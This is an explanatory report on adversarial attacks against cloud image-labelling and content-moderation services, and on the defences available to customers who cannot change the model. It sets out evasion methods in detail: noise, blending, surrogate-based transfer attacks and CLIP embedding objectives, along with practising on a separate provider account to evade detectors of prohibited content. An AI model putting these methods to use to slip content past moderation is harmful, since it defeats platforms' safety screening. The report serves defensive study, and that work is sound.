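# Adversarial attacks on commercial cloud image classifiers, and defences for customers who cannot change the model

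## What the customer of a cloud vision service can see and change

An adversarial attack on an image classifier deliberately alters a picture so that the classifier mislabels it but a person still reads it correctly. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Many of the best-studied defences assume that the defender owns the classifier and can retrain it, or at least look inside it. Many organisations can do neither, because they rent image recognition from Google, Amazon, Microsoft or a smaller firm, sending pictures over the internet and getting labels back.

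A cloud vision service is a model that a provider trains, hosts and updates. The customer is an organisation that calls the service from its own application, for example to categorise marketplace photographs, search a picture archive or screen uploads for nudity and violence. Customers pay per image and need no expertise in machine learning. They have no access to the model itself, so their options for dealing with an attack depend on which other parts of the process they control.

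### From upload to decision

A marketplace for second-hand goods might ask each seller for a photograph and file the listing by the labels that a cloud vision service returns. Until the upload, the seller controls everything about the file, including its pixels, dimensions, format and camera metadata. The marketplace, which is the service's customer, has the most freedom once its own application receives the file. Its engineers can refuse the file, shrink it, crop it, compress it again, or keep a copy to compare with later uploads. The seller can't see these steps directly, but a patient one can learn something about them from the thumbnail that the site displays.

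The application either sends the image file as base64, which encodes binary data as text without loss, or points the service to a copy in cloud storage. Google Cloud estimates that base64 makes the file about 37% larger. In *Supported image formats and dimensions*, it advises customers to shrink images to about 640 by 480 pixels before sending them, because larger ones slow the service down and gain little accuracy. It also warns that JPEG compression, which unlike base64 discards fine detail, can reduce accuracy. Customers who follow the advice on size already alter many of their images before the call, for reasons unrelated to security.

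After that point, the customer sees nothing until the answer arrives. The provider decodes the file, may rotate it, and scales it to the size its model takes. Rekognition, the vision service of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, resizes images internally "using a set of predefined ranges", according to *Image specifications*. AWS does not list the ranges there, but warns that a 1024 by 768 pixel picture and a 640 by 480 copy of it may return slightly different results. Google states a single resizing rule, for text recognition on images above 75 million pixels, and says that the service otherwise uses the original. Image classifiers generally take an input of modest, fixed size, so Google's system very likely does some further scaling. Rekognition follows the rotation flag in a JPEG's metadata but does not correct the orientation of PNG files, according to AWS's *DetectLabels* reference. Google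 Cloud's *Vision release notes* record that Google turned off the equivalent correction for text recognition in March 2021.

The provider may alter a picture before it reaches the model, for example by rescaling it, so the pixel values the model receives may differ from those in the customer's storage. Rescaling can undo an attack that depends on changes to individual pixels. However, the customer cannot retrieve the altered picture, and so cannot replay an incident with the exact input the model received.

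Only the provider controls the model, and neither the customer nor the seller has its weights, architecture or training data. The service returns a list of labels with scores to the customer's application, such as "Bicycle" at 97 and "Wheel" at 95. The customer decides how many labels to request, what score is high enough, and whether the listing goes under bicycles, goes to a moderator or is not published. The seller sees only that outcome. The customer also chooses how much the outcome reveals, which matters because it may be the only way a hostile seller can learn about the model.

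### Budgets, goals and access

To compare attacks, researchers limit how far the attacker may move from the original picture. This limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. A digital image is a list of numbers, usually from 0 to 255, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Subtracting the original list from the altered one gives a list of changes, δ, and there are two common ways of measuring its size:

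‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²)

The ℓ∞ measure is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 measure is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. Suppose an attacker changes four grey pixels from 120, 64, 200, 33 to 123, 60, 200, 33. The changes are +3, −4, 0 and 0, so the ℓ∞ size is 4 and the ℓ2 size is √(9 + 16) = 5. If the attacker instead changes all four values by 4, the ℓ∞ size is still 4 but the ℓ2 size rises to √64 = 8. Both alterations are therefore within an ℓ∞ limit of 4, but only the first is within an ℓ2 limit of 5.

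The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ measures can rank changes to a photograph in opposite orders. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Papers often rescale these to run from 0 to 1 and allow each to change by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, which most people would struggle to notice. Changing every number by that amount gives an ℓ2 size of about 12.2. Turning one black pixel white gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.7, but an ℓ∞ size of 1, the largest possible. A defence that holds under a budget, or size limit, set in one measure may therefore fail under a budget set in the other, and the figures are not interchangeable. Neither budget covers every change that leaves the subject of a photograph recognisable to people. Tilting the photograph by a few degrees, for example, can exceed both.

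An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one chosen wrong label, such as "motorcycle". The attack success rate is the share of attempted images on which the attack reaches its goal within its budget. What counts as wrong is clear for a research classifier that picks exactly one label per image, but cloud services return lists, so it depends on the customer's rule. If the marketplace uses only the first label, the attacker must change the top of the list. If it acts on any appearance of a particular label, such as a weapon, the attack succeeds once that label drops below the threshold or off the end of the list, even if every other label stays correct. Two research teams can therefore count the same response differently, which makes success rates against commercial services hard to compare.

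Attackers also differ in their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which show how much a small change to each number in the image would raise or lower a label's score. Finding an adversarial example is then largely a matter of computation. An attacker with black-box access can only submit images and observe the answers. Outsiders have only black-box access to a cloud vision service, and this includes the customer, who knows little more about the model than anyone else who opens an account.

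An adaptive attack is one designed to get around a defence the attacker knows about. Many defences that did well against attackers unaware of them have failed badly against adaptive attacks, so a test without one is weak evidence that a defence works.

### Two attackers, one of them out of sight

The marketplace could face a seller who can reach the model only by uploading photographs to the marketplace. This puts the attacker at a disadvantage, because each attempt passes through any filtering the marketplace applies and is recorded in its logs, and the seller's only feedback is what the marketplace shows. The marketplace can slow the attempts down, notice a dozen nearly identical photographs of bicycles uploaded within an hour, or close the seller's account.

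A better-prepared attacker opens an account with the same provider and develops the adversarial image there. That account gives access to the provider's standard model with full labels and scores. None of its traffic touches the customer's systems, so the customer sees only the upload of the finished image. Usage limits do little to prevent this because providers count each client's use separately. Google Cloud allows 1,800 label requests a minute per project by default, and requests from one project don't count towards another's limit. AWS allows each account 50 calls a second for each operation in its Northern Virginia region.

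An attacker can also practise cheaply. Google Cloud's *Vision AI* page offers new customers up to $300 in credits, and AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* page offers up to $200 to customers who joined in July 2025 or later. At list prices, either sum pays for labelling roughly 200,000 images, which an attacker could submit in under two hours at the default limits.

Still, the practice account reproduces only the provider's half of the process. It lacks the customer's cropping, compression and thresholds and, presumably, any custom model trained in the customer's own account. An image that works in the practice account can therefore fail on the marketplace, and the attacker must then guess why or test more uploads where the customer can see them. This is a real advantage for the customer, though a fragile one if it depends on secrecy. Monitoring can catch a seller who experiments through the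 marketplace, but only the provider could notice experiments run elsewhere.

### What the services return, and at what price

Google and Amazon document the responses of their label services in some detail.

| | Google Cloud Vision | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on labels | score and topicality, each from 0 to 1 | confidence from 0 to 100 |
| Length of the list by default | 10 labels | all labels at 55 or above, up to 1,000 |
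| Explicit content | five categories, each in a likelihood band | hierarchy of labels, each with a confidence score |
| Model version in the response | none | yes |
| Accepted formats | JPEG, PNG, GIF, BMP, WEBP, TIFF and others | JPEG and PNG |
| Size rules | 640 × 480 advised; 20 MB per image, 10 MB per request | 640 × 480 advised, at least 80 pixels a side; 5 MB sent directly, 15 MB from storage |
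| Price per 1,000 label calls | first 1,000 a month free, then $1.50; $1.00 above 5 million | $1.00 for the first million a month, then $0.80, falling in steps to $0.25 |

The likelihood bands come from SafeSearch, Google's detector of explicit content, and run from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Google says in *AnnotateImageResponse* that it uses the bands to keep results stable when the model changes. The bands also reveal less than decimal scores to someone probing the model, though Google does not mention this. Google's ordinary labels still have decimal scores. Topicality measures how relevant a label is to the whole picture, and Google says the service has filled in that field correctly only since a new label model of August 2024. Customers can change the default limit of ten labels.

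Amazon's documentation gives two different default thresholds, 55 in the *DetectLabels* reference and 50 in AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*. A customer whose safety rule depends on a label appearing in the list would do better to set the threshold explicitly. Customers can at least tell from the version number Amazon returns that the model has changed, which AWS says happens frequently. Google instead lets the customer choose between a "stable" and a "latest" model in the request, according to Google Cloud's *Feature* reference.

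Microsoft's Image Analysis tags pictures from a vocabulary of thousands of objects, scenes and actions, writes captions with confidence scores, and scores adult content against a threshold that the customer can raise or lower. Microsoft's *What is Image Analysis?*, in the edition for its Chinese cloud, lists a file size limit of 4 MB and permitted dimensions from 50 by 50 to 16,000 by 16,000 pixels.

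### What is out of reach, and what is left

Customers cannot use adversarial training, one of the most thoroughly tested defences for people who own their models. It involves repeatedly generating adversarial examples against the model as it learns and training it to label them correctly, which requires gradients and control of the training run. Customers also cannot patch a weakness they find in the model, but they can report it to the provider and wait for a fix.

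Amazon and Microsoft offer partial exceptions. Amazon's Custom Labels trains a classifier on the customer's own pictures, and Amazon also offers adapters that adjust its moderation model with as few as 20 annotated images. A customer could add altered images to either training set. That falls well short of adversarial training, because the altered images stay fixed while the model changes, and AWS still runs the training. Microsoft's *What is Custom Vision?* describes a product that lets customers export the trained model for offline use. They can at least inspect the exported model on their own machines, but Microsoft is discontinuing the product.

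The customer can still control what happens before and after the model runs. It can filter, clean or reject an image, send several slightly different copies to the service, and check the result against a second model. Once the labels are back, it can adjust thresholds and send doubtful cases to people. Rekognition connects directly to a review tool that forwards predictions below a chosen confidence, or a random sample. The customer can also limit how often each user uploads images and how much each user learns from the result. Because the provider's model may change from month to month, the customer can rerun a fixed set of test images at intervals.

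Several of these measures multiply the bill. A marketplace with a million photographs a month pays Amazon $1,000 for labels, or Google about $1,500. If it labels ten noisy copies of each photograph, it pays $7,200 at Amazon or about $12,500 at Google, even after volume discounts. Many businesses could afford to do this for a small class of risky uploads but would be reluctant to do so for every photograph. Human review costs far more per image than automated labelling.

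### Services on the way out

Multimodal models, which are general-purpose models that take images and text and answer in text, are starting to replace dedicated classifiers. Microsoft will retire Image Analysis on 25 September 2028, after which calls to it will fail, and has told customers to plan their migration by 25 September 2026. Support for Custom Vision also ends on 25 September 2028. For general image analysis, Microsoft directs customers to the GPT models or to Content Understanding, a managed service built on generative models. Customers who want a conventional custom classifier can still train one with Microsoft's AutoML product.

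Amazon has made a smaller cut, closing Rekognition's streaming video analysis and bulk image analysis to new customers on 30 April 2026 (*Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*). Accounts that had used them in the preceding twelve months keep access, and the rest of Rekognition, including label detection, continues as before.

Google has not announced plans to end its label service, which it sells alongside Gemini, its family of multimodal models. Google Cloud's *Vision API deprecations* list, updated on 4 July 2026, includes only celebrity recognition and a version of text recognition for customers' own premises, both of which ended in September 2025. Google is changing its custom-model products faster. It has directed users of its text and video training products to Gemini, though Google Cloud's list of retirements gives no date for the current image-training product. The same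 list gives 16 March 2027 as the closing date for Vertex Explainable AI, which explains a model's predictions, and points to open-source substitutes.

A customer who migrates to a multimodal model gets text back in whatever form the prompt requests. A rule such as "send anything below 80 to a moderator" then works only if the prompt asks for a score, and that score may not behave like a classifier's confidence. Attackers have also fooled multimodal models with adversarial examples. One of Microsoft's suggested replacements, Google's SigLIP, instead matches images to text descriptions and has public weights. A customer who runs it in-house can compute its gradients and retrain it, but an attacker can download the same weights.

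## Simple image changes that cause wrong labels

An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph without having its weights or any idea how it works. Adding random specks, rotating the picture, removing its colour or blending in a second picture can be enough, and an ordinary photo editor can do all four. These changes are easy to see and usually far exceed the perturbation budgets that researchers allow, but that may not matter to the attacker. For example, a seller who wants a marketplace to put a bicycle in the wrong category may accept a grainy photo as long as buyers can still recognise the bicycle.

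### Why ordinary edits work

The first layer of a convolutional network, the standard design for image classifiers in the 2010s, slides small filters across the picture. Each filter responds strongly where neighbouring pixels differ in a particular pattern, such as a vertical edge. Later layers combine edges into textures and then into parts such as ears or wheels.

Noise can add false edges to an image. Suppose three neighbouring pixels in a patch of a cat's fur have the values 120, 122 and 121. A filter that subtracts each pixel from the next gives 2 and −1. If noise turns the middle pixel white, at 255, the filter gives 135 and −134, which may be a stronger response than at the real edge of the cat's ear. With such pixels all over the picture, the classifier's later layers receive thousands of strong edges that belong to no object. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) point out in *Google's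 Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* that people cope better because human vision smooths out fine detail.

Blending takes a weighted average of two pictures:

blended = α × original + (1 − α) × second picture

With α at 0.2, a change of 100 across an edge in the original shrinks to 20, while the second picture keeps 80% of its contrast. Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, passed a cat picture blended in this proportion through the first layer of VGG19, a public network. The second picture already dominated the resulting features, although the researchers could still make out the cat. Software can often find and remove random specks because they differ statistically from a photograph, but it can't detect a second photograph this way.

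Rotating an image can cause a wrong label because a convolutional filter detects its pattern anywhere in the picture, but not at every angle. A network therefore learns to recognise tilted cats mainly by seeing tilted cats in training. Similarly, a model trained mostly on colour photographs may rely on colour and mislabel a grey copy.

Classifiers also rely on an object's surroundings. In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) turned the backgrounds of 100 animal photographs entirely black or white and left the animals untouched. Baidu's commercial classifier mislabelled 40% of the photographs with each background. VGG16, an older public network, mislabelled 68% with black backgrounds and 80% with white ones.

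### Random noise against Google in 2017

Hosseini and colleagues tested Google Cloud Vision through its demonstration website on 7 April 2017. They mainly used impulse noise, which randomly sets a chosen share of an image's colour values to 0 or 255. They started with a share of 5% and raised it by 5 percentage points at a time until the service returned completely different labels.

Changing Google's labels for 100 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection widely used to train and test classifiers, took noise at an average density of 14.25%, and a density of 35% was enough for every photograph. Google labelled one photograph of a gazelle "mammal" and "gazelle" with scores above 90%, but with 10% noise it returned "ecosystem", "leaf", "forest" and "flower". Face detection failed at a higher average density, 23.8% across 40 portraits. Filtering out the noise before submitting the images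 brought back mostly the original labels.

This is a large change by the usual measures. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise at 14.25% density has an ℓ2 size of roughly 73 or more on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 12 for changing every colour value by 8/255. But the attack took little effort. The noise was random, and its density rose in steps of 5 percentage points, so the average density implies fewer than three noisy submissions per photograph on average.

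### Four services and a hundred cats

Goodman and Wei, who worked at Baidu, extended the test to the services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, a smaller company that specialises in image recognition. They took 100 cat photographs from ImageNet and applied Gaussian noise (small random shifts to every pixel value), impulse noise, rotation and colour removal, each at four settings. In a separate test, they blended the photographs with another image. They counted an attack as successful if the service's top label was no longer "cat". They also measured how well each service labelled the unaltered cat photographs and 100 unaltered pictures of other animals.

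| Service | Unaltered cats labelled correctly | Other unaltered animals labelled correctly | Success of noise, rotation and colour removal | Success of blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 54% | 98% |
| Google | 97 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 98% | 98% |
| Microsoft | 58 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Clarifai | 97 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 98% | 98% |

Both kinds of noise caused wrong labels for nearly every image, except on Amazon's service. Goodman and Wei suspect that Amazon cleaned up images before classifying them, but a model trained on noisier images could have produced the same result.

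In 2019, Goodman and Wei replaced only 1% to 4% of the values with impulse noise, far less than the 14% that Hosseini and colleagues needed against Google in 2017. Different scoring rules probably explain much of the gap. Goodman and Wei counted an attack as successful once the top label changed, whereas Hosseini and colleagues required all the original labels to disappear. The 2019 figures therefore somewhat overstate the risk for a customer who acts on any label in the list, and the 2017 figures understate it for one who uses only the first label.

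The 100% success rate against Microsoft's service needs correcting, because the service had already mislabelled 42 of the 100 unaltered cat images and Goodman and Wei appear to have counted every wrong top label as a success. If so, the attack caused at most 58 of the 100 wrong labels.

The blending figures also overstate the problem. Success approached 100% only when the original made up 10% to 20% of the mixture, and it fell as that share rose. At those proportions the viewer mostly sees the second picture, so a service that labels it is arguably not wrong. Blending remains a concern mainly because the noise filters that Goodman and Wei tried on their own model did little against it.

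Amazon's 54% is based on only 100 photographs, so its margin of error is about 10 points either way. They also all show one kind of animal, so the figures may not apply to bicycles or weapons.

### Detectors of prohibited content

Li and colleagues tested services that flag prohibited images, where a missed label does more harm than an error in ordinary object recognition. They collected 100 images each of violence, pornography and politicians, the last because some platforms restrict political content, and ran them through whichever of these detectors Baidu, Google, Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft offered. Simple image processing, such as adding noise or changing the brightness, evaded detection for approximately 100% of the images. For noise and brightness, however, the researchers kept increasing the change until the detector failed, so the result does not show that small changes were enough.

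They also tried three methods that concentrated on the pixels of the main subject, two of which used the service's answers to choose what to change next. Success rates varied far more with these methods. The rate above 90% in the paper's abstract describes the best cases. The three methods reached 12%, 19% and 36% against Alibaba's pornography detector, and one of them reached only 8% against Google's violence detector. The methods needed up to a few thousand calls per image, and the team stayed within the providers' free allowances.

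The detectors missed many unaltered images. Of the 100 violent images, Google's detector flagged 30, Baidu's 32 and Alibaba's, the best, 67. For pornography, the count ranged from 54 at Microsoft to 95 at Baidu. Li and colleagues attacked only images that a detector had first flagged clearly, so the success rates against Google's violence detector are based on 30 images and leave out the 70 that would have passed without any attack. Some of those 70 might have gone to a human reviewer, since the researchers set aside doubtful results, such as images that Google rated "possible". Even so, missed unaltered images were a larger problem for customers in 2019 than deliberate evasion.

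Li and colleagues sent their files directly to the services in a lossless format, and noticed that JPEG compression made some altered images less effective. Fewer attacks might therefore have worked on a marketplace that shrinks and recompresses every upload. The team reported the weaknesses to the providers, who acknowledged them.

### What has improved since

The providers have replaced their models since these experiments. More recent tests mostly measure the effects of ordinary corruptions, meaning noise, blur, bad weather or poor lighting that a researcher applies at fixed strengths. These tests give some idea of what has changed, but they do not repeat the 2017 and 2019 experiments on general labels.

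Face detection services offer the closest comparison. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) includes a test of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's face detectors. Noise was among the hardest corruptions for Microsoft's detector. Google's handled noise better than the other two, perhaps because it filtered images first. Noise had caused Google's detector to miss faces in a 2017 test, so it may have improved, though the two tests used different pictures and noise levels.

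In *OODFace*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested three other commercial face services, from Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud division), iFLYTEK and Tencent, that judge whether two photographs show the same person. All three were at least 98% accurate on clean pictures. When Gaussian noise was added, average accuracy across five noise strengths fell to 10% for Aliyun, 26% for iFLYTEK and 49% for Tencent. JPEG compression made almost no difference to accuracy.

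Most of these failures were refusals. Aliyun found no face in 90% of the noisy images but was right 99% of the time when it gave an answer. A refusal is an inconvenience, and may even be the safe outcome, when a bank is checking a customer's identity. But if a platform screens uploads for certain faces, an attacker can evade the screening with an image in which the service detects no face.

Some multimodal models seem to handle noise much better. Kang and colleagues also tested four of them on corrupted faces. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 98.98% and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Plus 87.76%, while two open models scored 52.04% and 50.00%, about the same as guessing. All four scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 98, so the sample was probably small.

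*MMDT* (2025), a set of safety and reliability tests for multimodal models, covers more kinds of tasks, including counting objects. Each cell below shows average accuracy on clean pictures, then on corrupted ones.

| Model | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 50.0% → 43.1% | 51.9% → 23.8% | 50.6% → 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% → 60.6% | 67.5% → 46.3% | 59.4% → 45.0% |
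| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44.4% → 40.6% | 50.6% → 30.6% | 43.8% → 36.9% |

On average, noise did not lower GPT-4o's score, but zoom blur, which imitates a camera zooming during the exposure, lowered every model's score by at least 20 points. Part of GPT-4V's drop came from refusals to answer. All three models have since had several successors.

Open models from 2025 show a similar pattern. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) ranks the corruptions that most reduce accuracy on exam-style questions with pictures. For Google's Gemma 3 12B and the 4B and 8B versions of InternVL3.5, these are mainly blur, warping and resampling, and noise is not in the top five at any strength. The largest loss among these models was 12.3 points, for InternVL3.5-8B under strong zoom blur. Enlarging and shrinking are both on the list, which is relevant to customers who resize images before the API call.

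In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), an open multimodal model answered about 59%, 61% and 58% of questions correctly at three rising levels of noise. With blur, its accuracy fell from 59% to 55%. Differences this small are weak evidence that noise or blur reduces accuracy, because the same model improved by almost 4 points as overexposure got worse.

So noise, the easiest attack in 2017, is now much less effective against multimodal models, while blur has kept most of its effect. Customers can't infer an attack success rate from these results, because the tests apply each corruption to every picture and report the average, whereas an attacker can try several versions of one picture and needs only one to work.

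### What attackers do outside the laboratory

*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019), the largest study of altered images in criminal use, found these same visible edits. Among 4.04 million images from the Chinese social media platforms Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, it identified 4,353 altered pornographic advertisements, about one image in 930, that at least one of four detectors missed. Commercial detectors from Google, Baidu and Clarifai and an open model from Yahoo each caught between 28.5% and 39.7% of them, and 35.6% got past all four. Because the study included only images that at least one detector missed, these rates do not measure how often such attempts succeed overall.

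Yuan and colleagues looked for subtle adversarial examples of the kind that attackers compute from a model's gradients, and found none. To test their search tool, they made 200 such images, and the tool detected 196. They concluded that the advertisers relied on a fixed stock of visible edits. In one campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 images were variants of a single picture. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved, but most of the Weibo accounts were still active.

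Evidence from phishing supports the same conclusion. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then examined about 9,000 web pages that had left a security company's phishing detector uncertain in July 2022. Most looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found decades-old tricks. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they wrote, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

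They also argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works, and that counting queries understates the effort an attack takes because it leaves out human work. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed only 320 but was the last to submit. The third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. If people who attack image classifiers also choose the easiest method, a customer should deal with visible edits before subtler ones.

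Some better-known incidents described as adversarial attacks are of a different kind. MITRE (2023), the American non-profit that runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, cites an adversarial attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition that caused losses of over $77 million. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, names the victim as Shanghai's tax office and says the scheme began in 2018. AVID lists the case under adversarial examples but describes a hijacked camera. That is closer to impersonation than to altering a picture so that a classifier mislabels it.

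Other ATLAS cases are exercises. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* reproduces one in which MITRE's own testers fooled a commercial face identification service. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* records a successful attack on a production service on Microsoft's cloud by a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it. That team had the target model and its data, which an ordinary customer or seller would not have.

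More recent criminal cases have moved towards fabricated images. According to PromptRiskDB, security researchers reported in October 2024 that criminals could buy ProKYC, a tool that generates false identity documents and matching selfie videos to defeat identity checks. The recent malicious attacks given as examples in *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, September 2025) involved the computers that host AI systems and the software around generative models, not altered photographs.

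The lack of recorded incidents is only weak evidence that subtle attacks are rare. A successful one looks like an ordinary labelling mistake, and a customer who doesn't keep the original file has little to investigate. Cloud vision services may also be easier targets than most AI systems. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 industry practitioners, found that researchers often assume more access than real attackers have. But an attacker with a practice account at Google or Amazon has all the access that many black-box attacks require.

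## Attacks prepared on other models

A transfer attack needs less access than a practice account provides. The attacker downloads a public image model, which researchers call the surrogate, and uses its gradients to compute a small change to a photograph. The attacker then submits the altered photograph to a service whose own model is hidden. If the hidden model makes the mistake the attacker planned on the surrogate, the attack has transferred. A marketplace receives a single upload that looks like any other, so limiting how often each seller may upload does not stop the attack.

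### From surrogate to finished image

The attacker first chooses one or more surrogates. Attacks on conventional classifiers have mostly used networks trained on ImageNet. Attacks on multimodal models mostly use CLIP, a family of public models trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP converts a picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and pictures with similar content get similar lists. Many multimodal models contain an image encoder of this kind, which passes its output to a language model.

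The attacker then sets an objective. An untargeted attack can look for the change δ that most increases the surrogate's error on the correct label y:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y)  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original photograph, f is the surrogate, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the surrogate gives the correct label less probability. A targeted attack can instead start from a second picture t, such as a motorcycle, and bring the embedding of the altered bicycle as close to it as possible. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used this objective, summed over several CLIP models f₁, f₂ and so on:

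maximise Σₖ cos(fₖ(x + δ), fₖ(t))  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with the bicycle at (1, 0) and the motorcycle at (0, 1). An altered bicycle photo at (0.6, 0.8) would have a cosine of 0.6 with the bicycle and 0.8 with the motorcycle. A language model that receives this embedding would probably describe a motorcycle, although a person would still see a bicycle.

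Software finds δ by using the gradient to check whether raising or lowering each colour value would help. It moves every value slightly in the helpful direction, pulls back any value that has gone outside the budget, and repeats. With a budget of 8 levels out of 255, a value that began at 120 must end between 112 and 128. Each shift has almost no effect alone, but the effects add up because they all push the same way. If the change to each of the 150,528 values in a small photograph adds 0.0002 to the raw score of a wrong label, together the changes add about 30. Random changes of the same size would largely cancel out, so the random noise in the 2017 test of Google's service had to be much stronger.

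Finally, the attacker sends the picture, with no feedback to correct it, so a change that exploits a quirk of one surrogate will probably fail. Attackers reduce this risk by optimising against several surrogates at once and by varying the picture during optimisation, so that the change has to work under many conditions.

### Why separately trained models share errors

One possible explanation for why attacks transfer to cloud classifiers is that both the attacker's model and the cloud model were built from the same public networks. Goodman (2020), in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, assumed that the major cloud services extract features with well-known public networks or close variants of them. Developers often start from such networks, but outsiders can't check whether a particular provider did.

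Models that don't derive from the same earlier model can also come to organise pictures in similar ways. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 captioned pictures to two CLIP models and two open multimodal models, and compared how each model's layers arranged the pictures relative to one another. Some layers shortly before the last were more alike across models than the final layers. An attack designed around these late layers transferred much better than earlier attacks that used only the last layer. This is good evidence that shared structure matters for transfer, although only the providers can make the same measurement on commercial models.

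Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues optimised a random image to match the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". The result contained a figure resembling Musk and legible fragments of the words. When they gave it to Grok, xAI's multimodal model, as the basis for a new picture, Grok produced a realistic image of Musk smoking. At least some adversarial changes therefore contain a faint picture of the target, which any model that has learned the same concepts may pick up. If so, customers will find it hard to avoid the problem by choosing a different provider, and will gain less from checking one service against another.

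### From the first demonstrations to four services

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a surrogate on a hidden model's outputs and used it to attack models on commercial platforms. Goodman points out that the researchers had uploaded those models' training data themselves, so they knew more than an ordinary attacker would. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that targeted attacks built on one surrogate almost never transferred. Many did transfer when built on several surrogates, and this method also worked against Clarifai's commercial service.

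Goodman's own attack needed two queries per image. The first collected the service's label, which Goodman used to adjust the last layer of a public network. Goodman then optimised the image on that network to change its label and disturb the features the network extracted, and submitted the result as the second query. Goodman tested the services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai on 100 cat photographs and reported a success rate of over 90%, though the figure elsewhere in the paper is "almost 90%".

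This result has the same weaknesses as the earlier tests by Goodman and Wei, which counted any wrong top label as a success and included cat pictures that Microsoft's service already mislabelled. The changes were also not necessarily subtle, because success rose with the strength of the attack and the altered pictures only had to stay above 20 decibels on a standard measure of image quality. That allows a typical change of about 25 levels in every colour value, roughly three times the maximum under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

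### Laboratory findings on live services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, ran a far larger test on Google, Amazon, Baidu and Aliyun. They combined different surrogates, training methods and attack algorithms into 180 settings and applied each to the same 200 photographs, producing 36,000 altered images for object recognition. They made another 36,000 for classifying faces as male or female, a task Google's service did not offer.

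They also used a stricter rule than Goodman. For each kind of object, they listed the labels on each service that would count as correct. They counted an altered image as mislabelled only if none of those labels remained above a confidence threshold. The first two columns below give average rates for attacks built on ResNets, a common family of networks. The last column comes from a separate experiment with random patterns.

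| Service | No correct label left | Surrogate's wrong label returned | No correct label left, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

Aliyun returned the surrogate's wrong label more often than it lost the correct one, which is possible because a list of labels can contain both. These services would therefore rank differently for a marketplace that acts whenever a forbidden label appears than for one that requires a correct label. Mao and colleagues warn against using the figures to compare providers, since they tested only ten kinds of object.

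The averages are much lower than Goodman's 90%, partly because the rule is stricter and partly because they include many poor attacks. A competent attacker would not choose settings at random, and the study's regression coefficients imply that with the best combination tested, Google would return no correct label for about 45% of images. However, the rates also include any photograph that a service would have mislabelled without an attack.

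Mao and colleagues compared their results with six conclusions from laboratory research. On the live services, one held, two held in part and three failed. Laboratory studies had found that simpler surrogates were better and that the VGG family of networks produced unusually transferable images, but neither finding held on the live services. Surrogates pretrained on all of ImageNet were more accurate, but they made untargeted attacks slightly less successful and targeted attacks slightly more successful. If accuracy is the measure of resemblance, this result fits poorly with the idea that a surrogate works better the more it resembles the model under attack.

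The conclusion that crude attacks often transfer better than refined ones held up. A single large step along the gradient beat many small steps, probably because long optimisation fits the image too closely to the surrogate. Mao and colleagues also tested random patterns, which raised or lowered every colour value by a tenth of its range. They tried up to 1,000 patterns per photograph until one fooled the surrogate. These patterns used no gradients, but they beat the average optimised attack on every service. Much of what looked like transfer in 2022 may therefore have been the sensitivity to noise that earlier tests had found. The experiment can't settle this, because it did not compare patterns that fooled the surrogate with patterns that didn't.

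### Recent tests of dedicated classifiers

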